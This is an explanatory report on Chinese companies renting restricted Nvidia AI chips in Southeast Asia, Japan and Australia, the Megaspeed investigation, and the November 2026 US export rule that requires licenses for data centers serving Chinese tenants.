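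In Thailand, Datasection has planned a site and Megaspeed has a subsidiary, but reporters have not identified a large Chinese tenant. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Their growth is weak evidence of how many restricted Nvidia chips Chinese firms use, because a Chinese-owned operator needs a US license to own such chips. It can instead install ordinary servers or weaker chips, or rent the space to a foreign company that owns the restricted ones.

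American companies also rent out large amounts of computing power in the region. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the biggest US cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. It expects much of the region's new computing power to go to Chinese customers who have already reserved it.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion (chips ending up with people who are not allowed to have them). Japan is not on the list, although a Tokyo company has the largest rental contracts on public record.

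### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore operator, has become the best-known case because US officials suspect that it did more than rent out chips. It split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, in 2023. It soon bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through the US subsidiary of Inspur, the blacklisted Chinese server maker, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

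Later estimates for Megaspeed are higher. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, which would make it the largest importer of that hardware in Southeast Asia. At the roughly $52,000 per chip that Datasection is paying for its B300 servers in Sydney, $4.6 billion would buy about 88,000 chips. Megaspeed probably got more, since servers with older chips cost less.

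#### What the authorities suspect

Three separate suspicions are easy to run together, and only two of them would have been illegal at the time.

Megaspeed's chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia and appeared to be serving Chinese customers remotely, according to a New York Times report described by Cherney of Reuters. If Megaspeed was not Chinese-owned, this was ordinary overseas rental and legal until November 2026.

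However, it is unclear who owns Megaspeed. C4ADS describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If the ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Megaspeed needed a US license for every restricted chip it received after November 2023, wherever the chip went.

The most serious suspicion about Megaspeed is that it smuggled chips to China. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the company's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Megaspeed also bought equipment worth thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining where the money came from, according to Thairath Online's account of the same investigation. Bloomberg found no clear proof that chips had gone to China. The missing chips could be in a warehouse or an undisclosed data center, though tens of thousands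 is a lot to leave idle when Chinese and American firms are competing for them.

The US investigation began before the publicity. The Department of Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement of 16 November 2026 (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Singapore police have said they are investigating suspected breaches of domestic law.

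On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List. An exporter needs a license to send any item covered by US export rules to a company on that list, and BIS will presume denial for these seven. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the government cited a "significant risk" of diversion as its reason and did not find that any had occurred. As of early December 2026, neither the listing nor the joint statement is a criminal charge.

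#### What Megaspeed and Nvidia answer

Megaspeed denied all the allegations when Bloomberg published them. In November 2026 it was more cautious, saying it was examining its own chip export practices and welcomed appropriate scrutiny, according to AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). It also said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025, two months after the interview with investigators, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026).

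Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed doesn't contradict this, because a supplier may cut off a customer under investigation before reaching a conclusion. But Nvidia can't easily know, because individual chips are hard to trace once the server containing them has changed hands.

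Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, operates data centers in Southeast Asia that use Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted.

### Rented chips against chips at home

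*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, is the most detailed attempt to estimate China's total computing power. It divides the total into four parts and gives a 90% range for three of them.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
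| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

By the central estimates, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, and rentals add 56% to that. Rented chips would make up a little over a third of all the computing power Chinese firms can use.

ChinaTalk estimated the rental figure with a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gave each known project a range of possible sizes, then ran many thousands of trials, each of which picked a size for every project at random from its range and added them up. The estimate is the middle result. The analyst also multiplied the known projects by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals, which is close to a guess. ChinaTalk says the Oracle cluster in Johor is the biggest source of uncertainty.

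The Aolani, Datasection and INF Tech deals together come to about 53,000 Blackwell chips, or some 130,000 H100-equivalents, counting every planned chip. Adding 250,000 B300-equivalents in Johor brings the total to roughly 760,000 H100-equivalents. The Johor cluster, whose size is uncertain, therefore accounts for most of the known rented computing power.

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates an upper and a lower limit on how much Chinese firms rent. About 20 million H100-equivalents of American-designed chips were sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. King subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the clusters that serve the leading American AI labs, which left about 9 million that anyone could rent. This is the upper limit because it assumes Chinese firms rented every one. The lower limit, the total of reported deals,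 is about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is near it if the reports are accurate.

King also writes that rentals could be increasing China's computing power by more than 60%. That is similar to ChinaTalk's figure, partly because King's percentage is based on a smaller domestic stock. For 670,000 to be more than 60% of that stock, the stock must be below about 1.1 million. The same rentals would add 37% to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. The domestic stock also depends on the number of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, around 200,000 more than ChinaTalk does. If some of Megaspeed's chips are in China, they should be counted as smuggled rather than rented.

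In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two analysts compared numbers only after finishing, but Corvino concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Even if the total is correct, the split between rented and domestic chips could be wrong.

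The other check is a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader of the first article pointed out. It gives the country's AI computing power as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese official figures usually are, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's estimate for chips in China.

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance, so they undervalue chips such as the H20, whose strength is memory. They also assume that Huawei's published specifications are accurate. ChinaTalk says network delay probably prevents Chinese firms from using the rented chips for large-scale training. Delay does prevent this when the chips are scattered over many sites, but not when they are in one big cluster in a single building. The Financial Times' sources say large models are being trained in the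 region.

Better figures would have to come from the companies that own the chips. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

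## Why was renting legal until November 2026?

US export law controlled the movement of chips, and a chip in Malaysia doesn't move when an engineer in Shanghai runs a program on it. Since 2009, BIS had told cloud companies that selling computing power is a service, not an export. Officials and members of Congress tried several times to change this before the November 2026 rule, and they disagreed about whether BIS could do it without a new law.

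### Computing power as a service

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology (technical information such as blueprints and manuals). An export takes one of these items out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. The regulations also cover an "in-country transfer", a change in an item's user or use within one foreign country.

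In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the regulations applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion that they don't apply to providing computing power, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The customer sends in data and gets results back. Providers also did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

The results can be valuable, especially if they are the weights of a trained AI model. Under the opinion, a provider does not become an exporter when a foreign customer downloads the results. The customer isn't an exporter either, because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. BIS had no specific control on model weights until January 2025, and it never enforced that control.

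BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. An American company needs a license to send some encryption programs to certain foreign governments. BIS decided that the company did not need one to let those governments use the programs on an American server, provided they did not download them.

BIS never meant its opinions to be a complete set of rules for the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Each answered a question about specific facts. The 2009 opinion also warned that Americans still needed a license for any service they knew would directly help with chemical or biological weapons, or with missiles in certain countries. "Knowing" included being aware that the service was highly likely to help in this way. But the basic principle was clear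 enough for the industry to rely on. Wise, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, writes that cloud companies have built their compliance work on it for nearly twenty years.

The law was much stricter about who received the chips than about who rented them. Since November 2023, deliveries to Chinese-owned companies abroad have required a license. The same requirement applies to companies from Macau and from every country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). But it concerned deliveries, so any of these companies could still rent the chips.

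### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies. It would have limited most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, though approved companies could have obtained more. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to comply with the rest, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

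The limits alone would have left operators in Southeast Asia with fewer chips to rent out, but the rule also dealt with rentals directly. One exemption let companies ship chips without a license within a group of 18 places, including the United States, Japan, Taiwan and much of Western Europe. For some of these shipments, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips or rent out access to them outside the group, according to a summary on JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' articles. If the total order exceeded a TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first shipment. On its face, this would have stopped a Tokyo operator that used the exemption from renting the chips to engineers in China.

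None of this happened, because in May 2025, shortly before the first deadline, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and replace it. Chip companies and US allies had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the agency not to enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The replacement took a year and a half.

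#### A warning about military uses

BIS did issue a narrower warning on 13 May 2025. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says that training an AI model for a Chinese company may require a license if those involved know that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This could apply to:

- a company that sells chips to an operator for such training;
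- an operator that already has the chips and lets a customer use them for it;
- an American who supports the work in any way.

BIS went furthest beyond the 2009 opinion in its treatment of the operator. It reasoned that using the chips for a new purpose or a new user could count as an in-country transfer, even if the chips never left the building. It also threatened to put foreign companies on its Entity List for training such models, whether or not they had broken the law.

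The law firm Miller & Chevalier thought the statement put operators on notice, which might make it easier for BIS to argue later that an operator "knew" what a Chinese customer was doing. However, the statement did not prohibit ordinary commercial training. Tencent is on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, but that does not prove that a particular Tencent model is for military intelligence, and an operator usually can't see what its customer does with a finished model. Chinese companies kept renting, and the largest deals that reporters have traced became public after the statement.

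#### Confusion over the 2023 requirement

The withdrawal also unintentionally cast doubt on the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations and merged it into the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some exporters wondered whether the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring. If it had lapsed, ByteDance could have bought Nvidia's best chips for its own data center in Malaysia and would have had much less reason to rent.

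Shortly before BIS cleared this up, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found a flaw in how BIS had withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had not sent Congress and the head of the GAO the formal notices required for its policy of not enforcing the rule, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The flaw did not affect the 2023 requirement, because that requirement was older than the rule.

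BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the license requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) stated that the requirement also covered servers containing the chips.

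The guidance let "bona fide" data center operators that otherwise followed the regulations keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The guidance restated who could receive chips and added no restriction on renting them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had started on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, before the AI Diffusion Rule. The House of Representatives first passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

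The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers. That law lets the government control exports, reexports, in-country transfers and some activities of Americans. The bill would add remote access, which it defines as a foreign person using a controlled item over a network from a different location. The definition covers such use only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that it "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

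According to Latham & Watkins, the bill would cover every item under BIS's jurisdiction. That includes American products anywhere in the world and many foreign products made with American technology, so an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia would count. The bill would also cover chips inside the United States. Because its definition includes negligence, an operator could be liable for giving a banned customer access carelessly as well as deliberately.

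Passing the bill wouldn't ban any rentals by itself. BIS would still have to decide which items and customers need a license and how to judge the applications. It could restrict only AI chips used by Chinese companies, or go well beyond that. Baker McKenzie thinks many cloud services might escape control because the bill requires a finding of serious risk. The Senate version gives examples of what it is meant to stop, including training models that could help make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

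Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons introduced the Senate version in December 2025. It was still waiting in the Senate Banking Committee in March 2026, and by August the Senate had not passed the House bill either. The law firm Baker McKenzie doubted that the bill was politically important enough to get Senate floor time, but thought senators might pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single objection can block. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again, as they did in 2025.

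### The August 2026 review

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the issue more urgent. A senior White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The remote use itself broke no US rule at the time unless, for example, somebody had sent the chips to Thailand without a required license.

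The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* cites a Bloomberg report that the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began to review how Chinese AI companies got access to Nvidia chips abroad. It was compiling a list of countries from which smugglers sent chips on to China, and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The smuggling list was normal work for an enforcement office, but the rental list was unusual because it recorded legal business. The rental list was probably more useful for writing a new rule than for prosecuting anyone under the old ones.

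Such a list was also hard to make. According to The Next Web, documents reviewed by Bloomberg show that Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, but dealt with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company. The shell company was under a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owned. An operator in this position could truthfully say that its customer was a Singapore company.

The department had by then shelved several draft rules, including one to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. But in November, two people familiar with the process said officials were completing a rule on rentals, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. BIS released it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

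### Could BIS act without a new law?

Senator McCormick said in support of his bill that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone trains an AI model on American chips remotely. BIS's own opinions support this view, as does the wording of the 2018 law, which lists exports, reexports and transfers but not remote access. Congress also spent two years on a bill to grant BIS this power, which would hardly have been necessary if BIS already had it.

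But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict rentals without licensing them. It can require a license for the chips and make the license depend on who will use them, as it did long before the AI boom. The 2009 opinion discusses an exemption for shipping computers abroad that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS said this condition still applied to individual machines used for cloud services, and waived it only where a cloud spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 likewise required exporters to report certain remote users.

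The November 2026 rule uses this indirect method, and the Bureau of Industry and Security calls it "a logical extension of existing controls". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule considerably narrows the agency's old position on cloud services but doesn't completely overturn it.

McCormick was talking about a license for the access itself, so he and BIS could both be right. The indirect method is strongest for chips that haven't been shipped yet, because exporting them needs American permission anyway. It is much weaker for chips that a foreign operator already owns, because BIS has to argue that taking on a Chinese tenant changes the chips' user or use and is therefore a transfer. That argument is hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, since a cloud company's chips get a new user every time it signs up a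 customer. BIS can reply that it is free to revise its own opinions, and it presented the May 2025 statement as an update to them.

The method doesn't work for chips in the United States, because nothing leaves the country when a Chinese company rents a server in Texas, and only a transfer within a foreign country counts as an in-country transfer. ByteDance reportedly rented some of its Oracle chips in the United States, and BIS probably couldn't require a license for a deal like that without the Remote Access Security Act.

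The older rentals may also have carried some legal risk. The 2023 requirement covers chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. BIS could argue that this includes a cluster built to one Chinese tenant's design, for its exclusive use, even if a Japanese company owns it. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies "significant but contestable". An operator would struggle to contest them in court, because the 2018 law exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review of government agencies. The operator would have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

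## What does the November 2026 rule change?

Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a US license to ship restricted AI chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 333 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and every overseas rental whose size is publicly known is far above it. The rule doesn't ban rentals, and operators that already had Chinese tenants have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

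Another part of the rule requires a license for nearly all restricted chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Some journalists confused the two requirements or got the dates wrong.

### The license for data centers with Chinese tenants

The requirement that affects rentals most directly is in a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it applies when the sender has "knowledge" that a data center will give "direct or indirect access" to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which includes mainland China and Hong Kong. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

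The data center can therefore be in any foreign country, and the tenant's engineers can be anywhere. TikTok's staff in Singapore count as Chinese users because TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is in Beijing. Volvo Cars in Sweden would count too, because its controlling owner, Geely, is in Hangzhou. A summary above Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly places the data centers themselves in the arms-embargoed countries. Chips going to those countries already needed a license.

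The rule covers the chips that BIS already restricts, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It should not cover chips below the older performance limits, which Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under. US export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exception isn't available here, so the rule still covers a Taiwanese server that contains a restricted US-origin chip.

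BIS wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, so a company that rents chips only to answer users' questions must also be covered by a license. The new rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) where older rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the government's term.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial a Chinese-owned company faces if it wants to own the chips abroad. On paper, ByteDance now has a better chance of getting permission to rent B200s in Malaysia than to buy them for its own data center there. Case-by-case review led to large approvals for chips going to China earlier in 2026, but BIS might be much stricter about Blackwell chips, which it still won't normally let China buy.

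The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. A Chinese company that legally trains a model abroad can still download it.

### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of arithmetic speed that BIS also uses in its limits on single chips. To get the aggregate, license applicants add up the TPP of every chip, according to the August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A data center is over the limit if

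(number of chips × TPP per chip), added up over all chip types supplied to Chinese companies, is greater than 12,000,000.

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so an operator can supply up to 333 of them without reaching the threshold of 12,000,000. That allows at most 41 eight-chip servers or four of Nvidia's large 72-chip Blackwell racks. For the older H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800, the limit is roughly 760 chips.

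Renting 333 B200s would cost $9 million a year at the price in Datasection's original contract for Osaka, about $3.10 per chip per hour. That is a large bill for a startup but a tiny one for ByteDance or Tencent.

The big leases far exceed the limit. Datasection first agreed to supply 15,000 B200s, reportedly to Tencent, with an aggregate TPP of 15,000 × 36,000 = 540 million, or 45 times the limit. The 5,000 chips planned for Japan are 15 times the limit on their own, and the 10,000 for Sydney are 30 times. INF Tech's smaller cluster in Indonesia, with 2,304 chips, is about seven times the limit.

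A cluster below the threshold is still useful, but it is too slow for a company to keep up with the leading developers of 2026. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The largest cluster allowed without a license would have a little over a third of that speed, so the same work would take about five months.

TPP measures speed, regardless of how long the chips are used. As the rule is written, renting 1,000 B200s for a weekend puts an operator over the limit, just as a three-year lease does. This could affect ordinary cloud services that let customers start and stop servers as they like.

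#### Adding up sites and customers

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between neighboring buildings. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might treat them as one, and to consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. Most cloud companies connect their data centers in some way, and it isn't obvious how much connection makes them a unified whole.

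It is also unclear whether an operator must count its Chinese customers together. BIS refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rented 100 B200s in the same building, each would be below the limit, but together they would exceed it three times over. Adding them up seems more consistent with a threshold based on what the data center supplies, but an operator with many small Chinese customers would want BIS to confirm this.

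### Who has to check the customer?

Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. Deliberately avoiding the facts doesn't protect a company, because BIS can infer "knowledge" from that avoidance.

Several companies share this duty in the Datasection deals, including Nvidia, the server makers in Taiwan and Datasection itself. Each company that ships or resells the equipment now has a reason to find out who will ultimately use it. The duty still applies when NowNaw is the intermediary, because indirect access counts. It would also apply if the customer in a contract were a Singapore company that Alibaba owns through the Cayman Islands.

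An exporter also has to know how many chips the tenant will use and whether the operator's other sites are linked. Normally only the operator has this information, so exporters will probably demand it in writing before they ship. An exporter that asked sensible questions and received false answers is in a much better legal position than one that never asked.

### The exemption for recommender systems

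The license requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for social network users or products for online shoppers. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models, which it fears could help with weapons, spying and cyberattacks.

ByteDance, whose main product outside China is TikTok, could benefit most. It can apparently keep renting any number of restricted chips without a license, as long as it uses them only to select videos for TikTok users. It would need a license to run a chatbot on the same chips.

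The exemption is hard to police because the same chips serve both purposes. ByteDance could use a cluster for recommendations by day, when many people are watching videos, and for training a language model at night. The operator sees how much electricity the servers draw and how much data enters and leaves, but usually not the customer's programs. Recommender systems now also use large models that resemble language models, so even an operator with full access might struggle to classify a program.

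### Five countries with an additional requirement

Any export of restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a US license, whoever the buyer is. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A Malaysian bank that wants the chips for its own use, for example, needs a license even if it has never had a Chinese customer.

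American companies and foreign companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so Oracle can bring chips into Johor without a country license, but the shipment still needs a license if the chips are for ByteDance.

The subtitle of TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* is therefore misleading. It says that the rule blocks remote access in five countries, but the article correctly explains that the rule reaches data centers anywhere in the world. The table shows how the two requirements would apply to new shipments for the known rentals and for two invented cases.

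| Data center and customer | License because of the country? | License because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle in Malaysia, for ByteDance | No, but the exporter must report | Yes |
| Aolani Cloud in Malaysia, for ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
| Indosat in Indonesia, for INF Tech | Yes | Yes |
| Datasection in Japan and Australia, reportedly for Tencent | No | Yes |
| A Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers | Yes | No |
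| An American operator in Texas with Chinese customers | No | No |

The country requirement gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia. A local competitor has to wait for a license for each shipment, while Microsoft or Google only has to make sure somebody files a report. Zankore, the new Indonesian company that wants to contract a gigawatt of capacity, will need US licenses for its Nvidia chips even if it accepts no Chinese customers.

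According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older license requirements for other groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Chinese firms that were looking for Nvidia chips in the Middle East will find operators there under similar restrictions.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to a license requirement to have advanced chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's. The factory presumes such a chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer can show otherwise, and BIS has reduced the number of ways to do so.

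### When does it take effect?

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the government published it. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) mistakenly reported that it "takes effect in 90 days". The 90-day period applies to data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. New shipments to data centers with large Chinese tenants have needed a license since 19 November.

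| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | The 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Deadline for public comments |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days for existing rentals end |

It is an "interim final rule", which means it is binding now but BIS can change it after reading the comments. Morrison Foerster thinks companies should consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

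### Chips already installed and contracts already signed

The rule also covers chips that left the factory long ago. If a data center with only Japanese customers takes on a large Chinese tenant in 2027, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, an argument it first made in its May 2025 warning about military uses. The owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer must get a license first, whether or not it took part in the original purchase.

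A data center that was already supplying a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November must get a license within 90 days if it wants to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Under this wording, applying in time isn't enough, so an operator could miss the deadline because BIS is slow to decide.

The penalty is also oddly indirect. BIS threatens to withhold future chips from the operator, but does not say in this passage that continuing without a license would break the law. Perhaps it wanted to avoid a legal fight over chips that nobody has shipped, sold or put to a new use since the rule came out. An operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply, while one that plans to keep earning money from its current servers until they wear out has less reason to. BIS could still put that operator on the Entity List, which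 would make spare parts hard to get.

In its May guidance, BIS (2026) let operators keep using their chips only "until further notice". The November rule effectively ends that permission for operators with large Chinese tenants.

#### What this means for a contract like Datasection's

The rule can prevent an operator from fulfilling its rental contracts, even though it doesn't cancel them. Datasection's customer signed for three years. If a license came late or was never granted, the two companies would have to argue over who pays for the idle servers, and the answer would depend on what their contracts say about changes in the law.

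In August, none of Datasection's new sites was fully in operation. If a site was already supplying the customer above the threshold on 19 November, Datasection has 90 days to get a license; otherwise, it needs one before the site starts supplying at that level. Any servers that were still in Taiwan need a license before they leave, unless the short allowance for goods in transit covers them.

An operator could also keep its Chinese tenant but cut the lease below the threshold. For a 15,000-chip lease, this would mean giving up about 98% of the chips. To keep them all without a license, the tenant would have to spread them over 46 data centers with no links that count under the rule. The chips would then be nearly useless for training one large model.

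#### Data centers in the United States

The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because renting a server there involves no export. This is true even if TSMC made the chips in Taiwan and Nvidia imported them, because shipping something to the United States isn't an export under US law.

ByteDance could therefore try to replace some of its Malaysian capacity with American capacity, as it reportedly did with Oracle, though it would compete with American AI companies for the same chips. BIS could close off this option if the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act.

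### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS can count chips at a border or during an inspection, but inspecting a chip doesn't show who is using it from another country. To identify users, BIS relies mostly on records kept by the operator and its customers. These companies may be in several countries, and some may be shell companies. The rule is easiest to enforce against large, publicly listed operators that want to keep buying from Nvidia, and hardest against small private ones.

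A company that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent may no longer count as Chinese under the headquarters test, even if the same people are doing the same work. The duty to look into indirect ownership and control should reveal some of these cases, but an exporter would still have to decide what to do about them.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists enforcement capacity, the cost of compliance and the choice of countries among the open questions. The choice of countries is a fair question, since Datasection's home country, Japan, isn't among the five.

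There are doubts about the government's willingness to enforce the rule. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. BIS normally writes such rules itself and then asks other agencies for comments. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was standing in the way of action on chip exports.

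If McGuire is right, BIS didn't want the rule it has to enforce. But its enforcement arm had been mapping Chinese rentals since August, and a week after releasing the rule, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies. This suggests that at least part of the agency is prepared to act, or that the White House can make it act.

BIS is responding to these problems by pressuring the host countries. It says it will look for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It also threatens the companies involved with Entity List designations and temporary export bans. A country like Malaysia earns far more from exports to the United States than from renting chips to ByteDance, so the threat of import restrictions could matter more to its government than anything BIS can do to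 a single operator.

### Lenders and operators in Malaysia

Malaysia has the most to lose from the rule. On 13 November, three days before BIS filed it, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers in the country had come to a halt, according to banking executives. Lenders were already worried about the Megaspeed investigation and the prospect of new controls, so the rule doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

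Investors were still selective after it came out. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) takes its title from a remark by Samuel Tan, who heads a property consultancy in Malaysia. He thought projects that relied on Chinese customers or lacked a clear way to comply might struggle to get funding, though investors hadn't left the market.

A former manager of a Malaysian data center project, now in Shanghai, told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price and had set aside half of it for Chinese clients. They accepted the risk of a penalty for unused electricity because they expected the profit to be larger. He is a single anonymous source, and his estimate covers future projects, not existing data centers.

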